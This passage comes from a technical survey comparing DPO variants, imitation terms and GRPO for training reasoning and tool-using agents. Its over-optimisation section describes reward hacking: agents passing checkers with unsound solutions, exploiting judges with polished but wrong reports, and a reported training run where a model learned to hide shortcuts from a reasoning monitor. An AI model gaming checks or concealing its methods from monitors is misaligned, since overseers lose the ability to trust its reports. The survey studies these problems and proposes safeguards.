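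How much less likely the preferred turns became depends on whether the reported rewards include $\beta$. If they do, as in the usual definition, the average preferred turn in the worst run became about 2,300 times less probable. Tang prints the formula without $\beta$, which would mean the turn kept about 31% of its former probability.

The best run and the one with the banking failure make a useful comparison because they differ only in 50 extra steps. The worst run also had a higher learning rate and a smaller $\beta$. These learning rates are not comparable with those for the mathematics models, because Tang's runs trained only small matrices added to the model. Tang reports that the sign of the preferred reward separated good from bad configurations across all 16, but tested this on only one model and one benchmark. The reward is still worth tracking because computing the loss already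 produces it.

### Adding an imitation term

The most direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the probability of the preferred output itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

This is the SFT loss on preferred outputs, with weight $\lambda$. It adds $\lambda g_w$ to each update. In the earlier example with gradient lengths 1 and 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ at the start of training, any $\lambda$ above 0.01 would make the preferred output more probable.

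Pang and colleagues found such a term crucial when they trained a general chat model on written solutions. Xiong and colleagues tried it on Gemma-1.1-7B and got opposite results from two starting points:

| SFT before preference training | Rounds | Measure | M-DPO | M-DPO with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes over the data | 3 | GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| | | MATH | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps | 1 | GSM8K | 57.8 | 61.0 |
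| | | MATH | 27.9 | 30.1 |

They explain the difference by how much the model still has to learn from the preferred solutions. A model after 100 steps of SFT barely knows how to solve problems with Python, so it learns from imitating correct attempts. A well-trained model already produces such attempts, and further imitation concentrates its probability on fewer of them, so the pairs it collects for the next round are less varied. With the term, the well-trained model performed best after the second round and got worse in the third.

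The experiment doesn't fully support this explanation, because the number of rounds changed along with the starting point. Loss of variety causes harm in later rounds, and the undertrained model was trained for only one round, so the term might have hurt it too if training had continued. Each result also comes from a single run, and the differences are only about 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors.

These runs also show that a higher probability for preferred outputs is not always better. At step 200 of the third round, preferred attempts had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, while rejected attempts averaged −222 and −350. The term kept preferred attempts more likely, as intended, but the model without it solved more problems.

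The strongest evidence that the term helps agents comes from Chen and Yuille, who pair an expert's turns with the agent's own and call the term an *SFT anchor*. The table shows percentage accuracy on StableToolBench.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO without the anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |

Without the anchor, both models scored about ten points lower after training on the preference pairs than with imitation alone, and results varied more between seeds. Both versions of Agentic-DPO began with SFT. When that stage was skipped, accuracy was zero because the program could not parse anything the models wrote.

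Chen and Yuille also prove that the anchor and the pairs don't work against each other at the start of training. Let $q$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the expert's turn. If the rejected turn is a random sample from the reference model, the average gradients of the two losses with respect to the scores of the possible turns are

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q .$$

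They point in the same direction, so a small step on the combined loss makes the expert's turn more probable. A second proof shows the same for the rule used in practice, which rejects the most probable of the wrong turns sampled from the model.

The proof is little help in understanding displacement, however, because it holds only before the first update and assumes a model that gives each possible turn its own score. In such a model, the preferred turn gains probability even without an anchor, so the proof does not account for why removing the anchor did so much harm. Displacement through shared parameters is a plausible cause, but Chen and Yuille report only accuracy, not the probability of the expert's turns. Removing the anchor also removes most of the initial training signal, since the anchor's coefficient in these formulas is 125 times that of the pairs (0.5 against 0.004).

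These results conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can keep learning new things from an expert's turns, while a well-trained model's own successes mostly repeat what it already does. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, adding an imitation term on the model's own responses prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs led to higher refusal rates.

### Changing the preference loss

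Two newer losses try to limit displacement without adding an imitation term. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected output's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - f\,\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The update becomes proportional to $g_w - f g_l$. In the example with gradient lengths 1 and 2, the preferred output becomes more likely for any $f$ below 0.83, but the gap between the log-probabilities widens less. With $f = 0.8$, it widens by 2.04 instead of 2.6.

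Yang and colleagues proved that this trade-off depends on how the gradients of a pair's two responses align, and confirmed it on chat data. A model trained with $f = 0.95$ gave held-out preferred responses much higher probabilities than a DPO model did. When they set $f$ to 1.05, so that the rejected response counted slightly more than usual, the model soon produced unreadable text. This is further evidence that the rejected term causes the damage.

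The effect on response quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers a model grades from 1 to 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 and 6.88 with Qwen2. With Llama 3, seven of 16 settings of $f$ beat DPO, and the best scored 6.74. With Qwen2, only three did, and the best scored 7.04. Both models scored well below DPO with $f = 0.5$. The best setting differed between the models, so anyone using the method would have to tune $f$.

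In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the penalty that holds the model near its reference. They show that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset instead of all possible responses. Under the narrower penalty, if some response outside the data has a higher reward, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty whose minimum lies where the probability is unchanged. In practice, it replaces $\beta$ for each output by

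$$\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} .$$

If a preferred response's probability falls to half its reference value, its coefficient doubles, so the loss pushes the probability back up more strongly. The loss also stops lowering a rejected response's probability much sooner than DPO does.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the original model.

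| Passes over the data | DPO, win rate (%) | SquaredPO, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO did more to prevent harm from long training than to improve the summaries, since its win rate of 51% made it barely better than the original model.

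These papers mainly tested single responses and report no results for either loss on tool-using agents. SquaredPO may be hard to apply to whole trajectories. Its formula implies that the loss stops raising a preferred output's probability once it reaches $e$ times (about 2.7 times) its value under the reference model, and starts lowering it beyond that point. A 500-token attempt reaches this limit when its log-probability rises by an average of 0.002 per token, while a 70-token turn reaches it at about 0.014 per token. If a good turn starts at a probability of 1%, the loss stops raising it at about 2.7%, so making that turn common would take several rounds of training, with the reference model updated between rounds.

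## Over-optimisation: when the label improves and the agent does not

Training can also go wrong because the labels reward something other than good work. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the training signal keeps improving while real performance stalls or falls. It can come from wrong labels, from a learned judge that the agent learns to exploit, or from errors carried over from one round to the next, and these causes need different remedies.

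### False successes

An answer checker gives the same label to a sound solution of the clips problem and to an unsound one that doubles 48, subtracts 24 and prints 72. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and 5% of the attempts at each type are such false successes. The model makes ten attempts per problem, and each round of training makes every accepted attempt four times as probable relative to the rejected ones.

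| | Easy problems: sound / false / failed (%) | Hard problems: sound / false / failed (%) | New pairs that prefer a false success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 5 / 35 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 25 |
| After round 1 | 81 / 7 / 12 | 15 / 15 / 69 | 32 |
| After round 2 | 89 / 7 / 3 | 32 / 32 / 36 | 41 |

The share of solutions the checker accepts rises from 37.5% to 80%, but the share that are sound rises only from 32.5% to 61%. The training pairs get worse because the model stops failing on easy problems, which then drop out of training. More and more pairs therefore come from hard problems, where half of the accepted attempts are unsound.

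The model still improves in this example. Sound and false successes get the same reward, so training never favours one over the other on a given problem. Real performance can fall only if the bad habit spreads to problems the model used to solve properly. Ignoring error messages could spread this way, and Xiong and colleagues' filter for memorised answers removes the attempts that would teach it.

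Few of the studies above measured how often their labels were wrong. Lu and colleagues found two faulty steps in their sample of accepted solutions, so at most 2.3% of the solutions in that sample were false successes. A keyword filter had already removed some suspicious solutions. The rate should be much higher where correct answers are easy to guess. If a model knows the answer to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, one in seven of its correct answers is a guess.

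### Unintended end states and noisy process labels

For a tool-using agent, the checker usually inspects the final state of the environment. In the lamp example, a program that only checks whether the lamp order is cancelled would also accept an agent that cancelled both orders. Comparing the whole database with the intended one would catch this mistake, but it would still miss an agent that cancelled the right order and then promised the customer a refund she won't get.

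A preference for short attempts makes such gaps more dangerous. Cancelling both orders without opening them takes fewer turns than opening each one first. Some recipes described earlier prefer the shorter of two successful attempts, so they would favour the careless attempt over the careful one whenever the checker accepted both. Repeated training can then make the careless approach the agent's usual behaviour.

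EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures this kind of exploitation by scoring the same attempts with an insecure checker and a secure one. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent success comes from exploits. In many variations of online reinforcement learning, small open models learned to exploit the insecure checker very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Preference training should have the same limit, because an exploit can't appear in a preference pair until the agent has tried it. Stronger agents may still find exploits without being prompted to look for them.

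Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The approach could help show whether a habit spreads during preference training because the checker rewards it or because it happens to accompany something else the checker rewards.

Process labels are often wrong too, but their random errors largely cancel over many different pairs. These errors do more harm if the model trains on the same few pairs repeatedly, because it can then lower the loss by memorising each wrong label. Systematic errors, such as those a model makes when it judges its own steps, don't cancel.

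### A judge that can be exploited

A learned judge can go further than a faulty checker and prefer a bad attempt to a good one. Suppose an agent writes reports, and a judge model gives a sound report 1 point, a plainly wrong one 0 and a polished but wrong one 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, and with each round reaching its optimum and using the previous model as its reference, the shares develop as follows:

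| | Sound (%) | Polished but wrong (%) | Plainly wrong (%) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49 | 1 | 50 | 0.51 |
| After round 1 | 78 | 12 | 11 | 1.01 |
| After round 2 | 47 | 52 | 1 | 1.51 |

The judge's score rises by about the same amount in both rounds. In the first round, most of the gain is real, because sound reports replace plainly wrong ones. In the second, polished but wrong reports replace sound ones, and the agent ends up slightly worse than it started. A researcher who inspected 50 reports at the start would probably have found no polished but wrong ones.

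Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in a controlled setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the data for a second, proxy reward model, then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. They found that too much optimisation of the proxy can lower the gold score, and that the shape of the curve of gold score against amount of optimisation depends on the optimisation method.

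### The curve for direct preference methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a group that includes two of DPO's inventors, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. With $m$ for the margin between the two implicit rewards, the losses on a pair are

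$$-\log \sigma(m) \ \text{ (DPO)}, \qquad (m-1)^2 \ \text{ (IPO)}, \qquad \max(0,\, 1-m) \ \text{ (SLiC)}.$$

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones at four points during one pass over the data and again at the end.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from its reference. Models with a weak penalty did best after only 25% of the data and then declined, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, whose loss rises again if the margin exceeds 1. SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though its loss stops rewarding a larger margin beyond 1, so limiting the incentive to widen the margin may not be enough.

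Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. If $R$ is the gain over the reference model, the whole gain is gone at $e\,d^*$, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fitted the data about equally well, and a quadratic that starts from zero loses the whole gain at only four times the divergence. The data therefore support the hump but say little about how fast performance falls far beyond it.

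For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had any clear relationship with the win rate, so these usual statistics could not be used to detect over-optimisation. Small models relied heavily on length as a cue, but a version of DPO with a length penalty still over-optimised, perhaps more strongly.

They attribute this to the preference pairs, which leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two pairs, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor. If the probabilities start out equal, any policy that keeps them equal has the same loss, whether it gives each response half the time or almost always gives the third, which appears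 in neither pair. Likelihood displacement is one way training can move the policy towards that unseen response. Some loss of probability is compatible with progress, however, as the win rate at first rose while preferred summaries became less probable.

These experiments covered single responses and fixed sets of human preferences. An agent that collects fresh attempts each round gets new evidence about its current behaviour, which should correct some of this drift. The peak may therefore be in quite a different place for agents. The finding more likely to carry over to them is that the peak can't be located from the training loss.

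### Errors carried from round to round

In an iterative loop, a mistake learned in one round can become part of the reference model for the next. Suppose an agent should always ask for confirmation before cancelling an order, but does so in only half of its attempts. In round 1, training on faulty labels quadruples the odds of skipping the question, so the agent asks only 20% of the time. In round 2, training on correct labels quadruples the odds of asking.

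If the reference is the model from round 1, the correct labels only reverse the first round's mistake, and the agent returns to 50%. If the reference is still the initial model, the optimum is 80%, because the starting point doesn't include that mistake. But a fixed reference discards what the agent correctly learned in round 1, and Gemma did much better with a moving reference.

The merged reference model in *TPMM-DPO* is a compromise between the two. If $\theta^{(t)}$ are the parameters after round $t$, with $\theta^{(0)}$ for the SFT model, the merged parameters are

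$$\theta^* = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\alpha_t$, to make the merged model give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term in the training objective favours spreading the weights over several models. In the confirmation example, if averaging the parameters also averaged the log-odds, an equal mixture of the first two models would ask 33% of the time, and the correct second round would raise this to 67%.

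The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and chat data. After each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model paired them, and a program deliberately swapped a fixed share of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model. These are the win rates in percent after rounds 1, 2 and 3:

| Labels swapped | Iterative DPO | With merged reference |
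|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but peaked in the second round when 10% or 30% of labels were swapped. Each drop after the peak was only about two points, roughly what chance could produce with 1,000 test prompts. But with 10% swapped, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset also fell in the third round, from 57.4% to 51.1%. So did the average score from the reward model that had labelled the pairs, from 0.621 to 0.589. Exploiting the reward model would have raised that score, so exploitation doesn't explain the decline.

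The bottom row is weaker evidence of accumulating errors than it may seem. When 70% of the labels are wrong, most pairs mark the worse response as preferred, so each round of training on them makes the model worse even if errors don't accumulate.

Merging also probably doesn't work mainly by containing label errors, though *TPMM-DPO* argues that it does. In the third round it added 8.7 points with 10% of labels swapped, but it also added 6.9 points with none swapped. The benefit seems to be more general, perhaps because averaged models are more stable. A simple average of the models reached 63.7% in the third round, against 68.4% for learned weights. rDPO, a loss that corrects for the expected rate of swapped labels, reached 65.9%, which is most of the improvement that learned weights made over ordinary iterative DPO. Correcting the labels' effect directly may therefore be nearly as useful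 as changing the reference. None of these experiments involved agents or tools.

### Judging what the model writes in its reasoning

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can catch bad methods that an outcome label misses. But training on its judgments may change what the agent writes about its methods more than the methods themselves.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts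 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

If those solution features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

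Google's finding came from a penalty in a training run, not from preference pairs, so extending it to step-level pairs is an inference, but the form of the loss gives a reason to worry. Suppose two attempts contain the same program, which prints the expected answer without calculating it. In the first, the model writes beforehand that it will do this, and in the second it writes only the program. A judge that objects to the announcement will reject the first attempt. Because the programs are identical, their contributions to the loss largely cancel, and most of the training signal falls on the announcement. The pair therefore teaches the model to leave out the announcement and does little to discourage the shortcut.

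Keyword filters could have a milder version of this effect. If a filter removes every solution that contains the word "error" from the preferred side, it also removes solutions in which the model noticed and fixed a mistake. It's safer to detect shortcuts from the program or the final state of the environment and reject both attempts.

### Safeguards with some evidence

*Held-out tasks.* Since the loss and ranking accuracy don't track quality, researchers have to run the agent on tasks that supplied no training pairs. They also need one set of tasks for choosing a version and another for reporting its score. If 16 agents each solved 35% of tasks on average, and each was tested on a different set of 375 tasks, the highest score would overstate that agent's ability by about four points. Using the same tasks for all 16 reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The check on held-out tasks should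 be stricter than the one used in training, since otherwise an agent that exploits a gap in the training check can score well on held-out tasks the same way.

*Early stopping.* The early peaks that Rafailov and colleagues found are the best evidence for testing frequently. Pipano and colleagues saw a similar decline in their DPO summariser, trained with a $\beta$ of only 0.01, and ETO's agents also got worse in later rounds. Testing every 50 updates, as Xiong and colleagues did, would catch a peak within a round that a single test at the end could miss.

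Executable checks, such as running a program or inspecting a database, keep the judge's bias toward polished writing out of the label, but they can still miss things that matter. EleutherAI's comparison of two checkers suggests a practical way to test for this. Researchers can train with the ordinary check, score a sample of the successes with a stricter one, and see whether the share that fails grows from round to round. In the lamp example, the stricter check would look for changes to any other order.

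Collecting new labels each round helps most when errors are random. If each label is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three independent labels is wrong 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. *LoopTool* also benefited from correcting faulty labels between rounds. But a biased judge will repeat its mistake on every new attempt. Iterative DPO with 10% of its labels swapped declined in the third round, even though every round had new responses and new labels. In such cases the labels need checking, for example by having a person read a random sample of the preferred attempts before each round.

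## Comparison with imitation and online reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn from its own attempts without preference pairs. In rejection sampling, or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a program keeps the successful attempts and the model learns to imitate them. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, scores each attempt against others at the same task and uses the failures as well. Like iterative DPO, both methods use several attempts per task and a way of checking the results.

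### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the clips problem and gets two right. RAFT raises the log-probability of the two right attempts and ignores the others. GRPO gives attempt $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{d},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here both are 0.5, so right attempts get +1 and wrong ones −1. (The full method also limits the size of each change and usually adds a penalty for leaving the reference model.) DPO draws one right and one wrong attempt and leaves the other two unused.

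The table shows each attempt's weight in the first update, with $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. Only the relative weights within a row matter, because the learning rate rescales the whole row.

| Method | Right 1 | Right 2 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DPO, one pair | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| DPO, all four pairs | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

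With all four pairs, DPO's first update points in exactly the same direction as GRPO's. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the general formula for GRPO. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of right and wrong attempts, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big).$$

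Truong and colleagues prove a matching result for whole attempts with right-or-wrong rewards. If we ignore GRPO's limit on the size of changes, both methods add up contrasts between a right and a wrong attempt, and differ only in the positive weight they give each contrast.

DPO and GRPO still differ in how they weight attempts. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model learns to favor the right attempt over the wrong one, whereas GRPO keeps updating the model on a task as long as new attempts include both right and wrong answers. GRPO also gives less weight to groups with an uneven split of right and wrong attempts. Its weighting factor is 0.5 when four of eight attempts are right and 0.33 when only one is, while a DPO pair from either group starts with the same weight.

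If all four attempts are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and DPO has no pair to train on, but RAFT still trains on all four. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all incorrect.

Ignoring failures costs RAFT less than the table suggests. If the model has just made a very large number of attempts at a problem and solves it with probability $p$, the gradients average to zero over all attempts, because probabilities sum to one. So $p\,\bar g_+ + (1-p)\,\bar g_- = 0$, which gives

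$$\bar g_+ - \bar g_- = \frac{\bar g_+}{1-p}.$$

On that problem, imitating successes and contrasting them with failures initially move the model in the same direction. Failures become useful because in practice samples are small and training makes many updates on the same attempts. The factor $1/(1-p)$ also shifts weight towards problems the model already mostly solves.

### Imitating successes or learning from failures too

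Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with M-DPO on four models that solve mathematics problems with Python. Each cell gives the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

| Starting model | SFT | RAFT | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
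| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

RAFT improves on SFT every time, but by at most 2 points. M-DPO beats RAFT by 2.1 to 4.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 3.9 on MATH. Much of this lead depends on masking the interpreter's output. Without the mask, DPO's lead over RAFT shrinks by about two-thirds on average, to between 0 and 2.5 points. On Gemma-1.1-7B, M-DPO was already ahead of RAFT after one round, so the later rounds don't explain all of its lead.

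The starting models had little left to gain from imitation because SFT had already trained them on a stronger model's solutions. Xiong and colleagues point out that this stage can count as a form of RAFT. They therefore conclude only that, after SFT, models learn more from the same samples when the training method also uses failures.

Imitation is the better choice for an untrained agent until it can succeed fairly often. When Song and colleagues trained a WebShop agent without expert attempts, preference training alone made it worse, but imitating its own best attempts improved it greatly.

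### GRPO against DPO with fresh samples

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison of DPO and GRPO. They also used GRPO to train the Llama 3.1 model from their experiments with refreshed attempts. The model used no tools. NuminaMath is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks, here with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
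|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, attempts from the starting model | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GRPO beats DPO trained on old attempts by 2 to 4 points in mathematics and 16 to 20 in chat. Training DPO on fresh attempts closes nearly all of this gap. DPO then matches GRPO in mathematics, beats it on AlpacaEval and trails it on Arena-Hard. Most of the apparent advantage of online reinforcement learning over DPO therefore comes from using fresh attempts.

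Two further experiments support this interpretation. The first paired every right answer with every wrong one, so that DPO used all the samples, as GRPO does. The second added the GRPO loss to this version. Neither change made a substantial difference.

DPO needs only two attempts in memory for each update on a problem, which makes training easier on limited hardware. But it was less stable, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to change a constant in the optimiser because learning often suddenly diverged. This made divergence less common. They ran GRPO only on fresh attempts, so the study doesn't show how well it would work with stale ones.

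### GRPO with two attempts

DPO and GRPO are closest when GRPO makes only two attempts per problem. If one is right and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is half the difference between the two gradients. This is a DPO update with a constant weight. On these grounds, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is a form of contrastive learning, and question the common belief that it needs large groups. In their experiments, two attempts per problem kept 98.1% of the performance of sixteen, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

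How well this works should depend on the supply of tasks. A group of attempts at a task is usable if it includes both a success and a failure. If an agent solves each task 5% of the time, 9.5% of groups of two attempts are usable, compared with 56% of groups of sixteen. Sixteen attempts therefore give 0.76 usable groups on average when split evenly over eight tasks, but 0.56 when all are made on one task. Spreading attempts thinly is practical with thousands of problems, but with 200 hand-built environments it would leave most of them without a usable group in any one pass.

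Other measurements fit this account. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 attempts with 7-billion-parameter models. The models always learned more from the same number of problems when groups were larger, but smaller groups worked better when compute was limited. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that each update moved a 4-billion-parameter model along only about two directions, whether a group had two attempts or eight. The model still learned faster on GSM8K with larger groups, because they gave more accurate estimates of those directions. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no further gain beyond eight attempts.

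### Head-to-head results for tool-using agents

Mathematics problems require only one response and no interaction with an environment. For agents that use tools, Chen and Yuille trained the same models with imitation, ETO, which learns from pairs of whole attempts, GRPO, and their own Agentic-DPO, which contrasts an expert's turn with the agent's likely mistake. The table gives percentages for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, averaged over three seeds. DFT is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a reweighted loss, and Mind2Web tests single steps on recorded websites.

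| Training | StableToolBench | tau-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT, varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 93.0 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On tau-bench retail, where the agent talks to a simulated customer over many turns, GRPO and Agentic-DPO differ by 1.4 points, well within the variation between seeds. With each of the two smaller models, Agentic-DPO leads by 3.1 points (35.2 to 32.1 with 2 billion parameters, 38.5 to 35.4 with 4 billion), or a little over two standard errors. These results compare whole recipes, since Agentic-DPO also includes an imitation term and varied formats.

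GRPO beats ETO, which trains on preference pairs of whole attempts, at all three model sizes here, by 3 to 4 points with the smaller models and by 19 with the largest. ETO's results with the largest model varied widely between seeds. An agent in a long conversation with many chances to go wrong seems to benefit from either fresh attempts or comparisons of single turns. ETO's pairs provided neither within a round.

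On StableToolBench, GRPO with a 9-billion-parameter model scored below imitation with varied formats. Chen and Yuille used groups of four attempts and found that on many states all four got the same label, which left GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. If the model is right 90% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. They could not run GRPO on Mind2Web because it consists of recorded actions and provides no step-level reward.

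On tau-bench with the 9-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with SFT, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO because it needs new multi-turn rollouts. With the 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO used a quarter of the expert attempts to reach the same accuracy as varied-format imitation on all of them. Sampling more than two to four alternatives per turn added little, and the largest model did best after a single refresh of its rejected turns.

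Preference training also transferred better than imitation in one test. Chen and Yuille trained the 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples, and tested it on version 3 of BFCL without further training. On the benchmark's "Live" part, SFT lowered the score from 56.1 to 51.5, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2.

GRPO uses more resources than Agentic-DPO, but it gives the agent experience of the states that its own mistakes lead to. Agentic-DPO trains only on states along the expert's path, and Chen and Yuille expect online training to remain better for tasks that require exploration far beyond that path.

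### Credit for single turns in reinforcement learning

GRPO with only a final reward has the same fault as trajectory-level pairs. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if one bad turn in ten makes the attempt fail, training lowers the probability of all ten. Researchers in reinforcement learning have responded by scoring turns separately, much as those working on preference pairs did.

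GiGPO does this by finding states shared by several attempts and comparing the turns that followed. Like the matching of finished attempts described earlier, it needs no extra rollouts, but it works only where states recur. Tree methods branch from a shared history, as the search for turn-level pairs does. AgentPRM uses a separate reward model to score each step.

A fourth approach borrows directly from DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the agent and score each turn by

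$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

This is the implicit reward of DPO for a single turn. Instead of learning from pairs, $\pi_\phi$ learns to make $\sigma(\sum_k r_k)$ predict whether the whole conversation succeeded. A normalised version then divides the final reward $R$ among the turns:

$$\tilde r_k = R\,\frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}},$$

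where $\eta$ controls how evenly it is shared. If three turns score 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 1$, a successful conversation gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In simulated tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, Wang and colleagues found that these rewards improved on sharing the final reward equally, both with GRPO and with two other reinforcement learning methods. Scores for whole turns also settled much faster during training than scores for single tokens. But the normalised version provides little information about failures. If $R$ is 0, every turn gets 0, and GRPO then penalises the third turn of a failed attempt according to how much credit the third turns of successful attempts earned, regardless of what the agent did in that turn.

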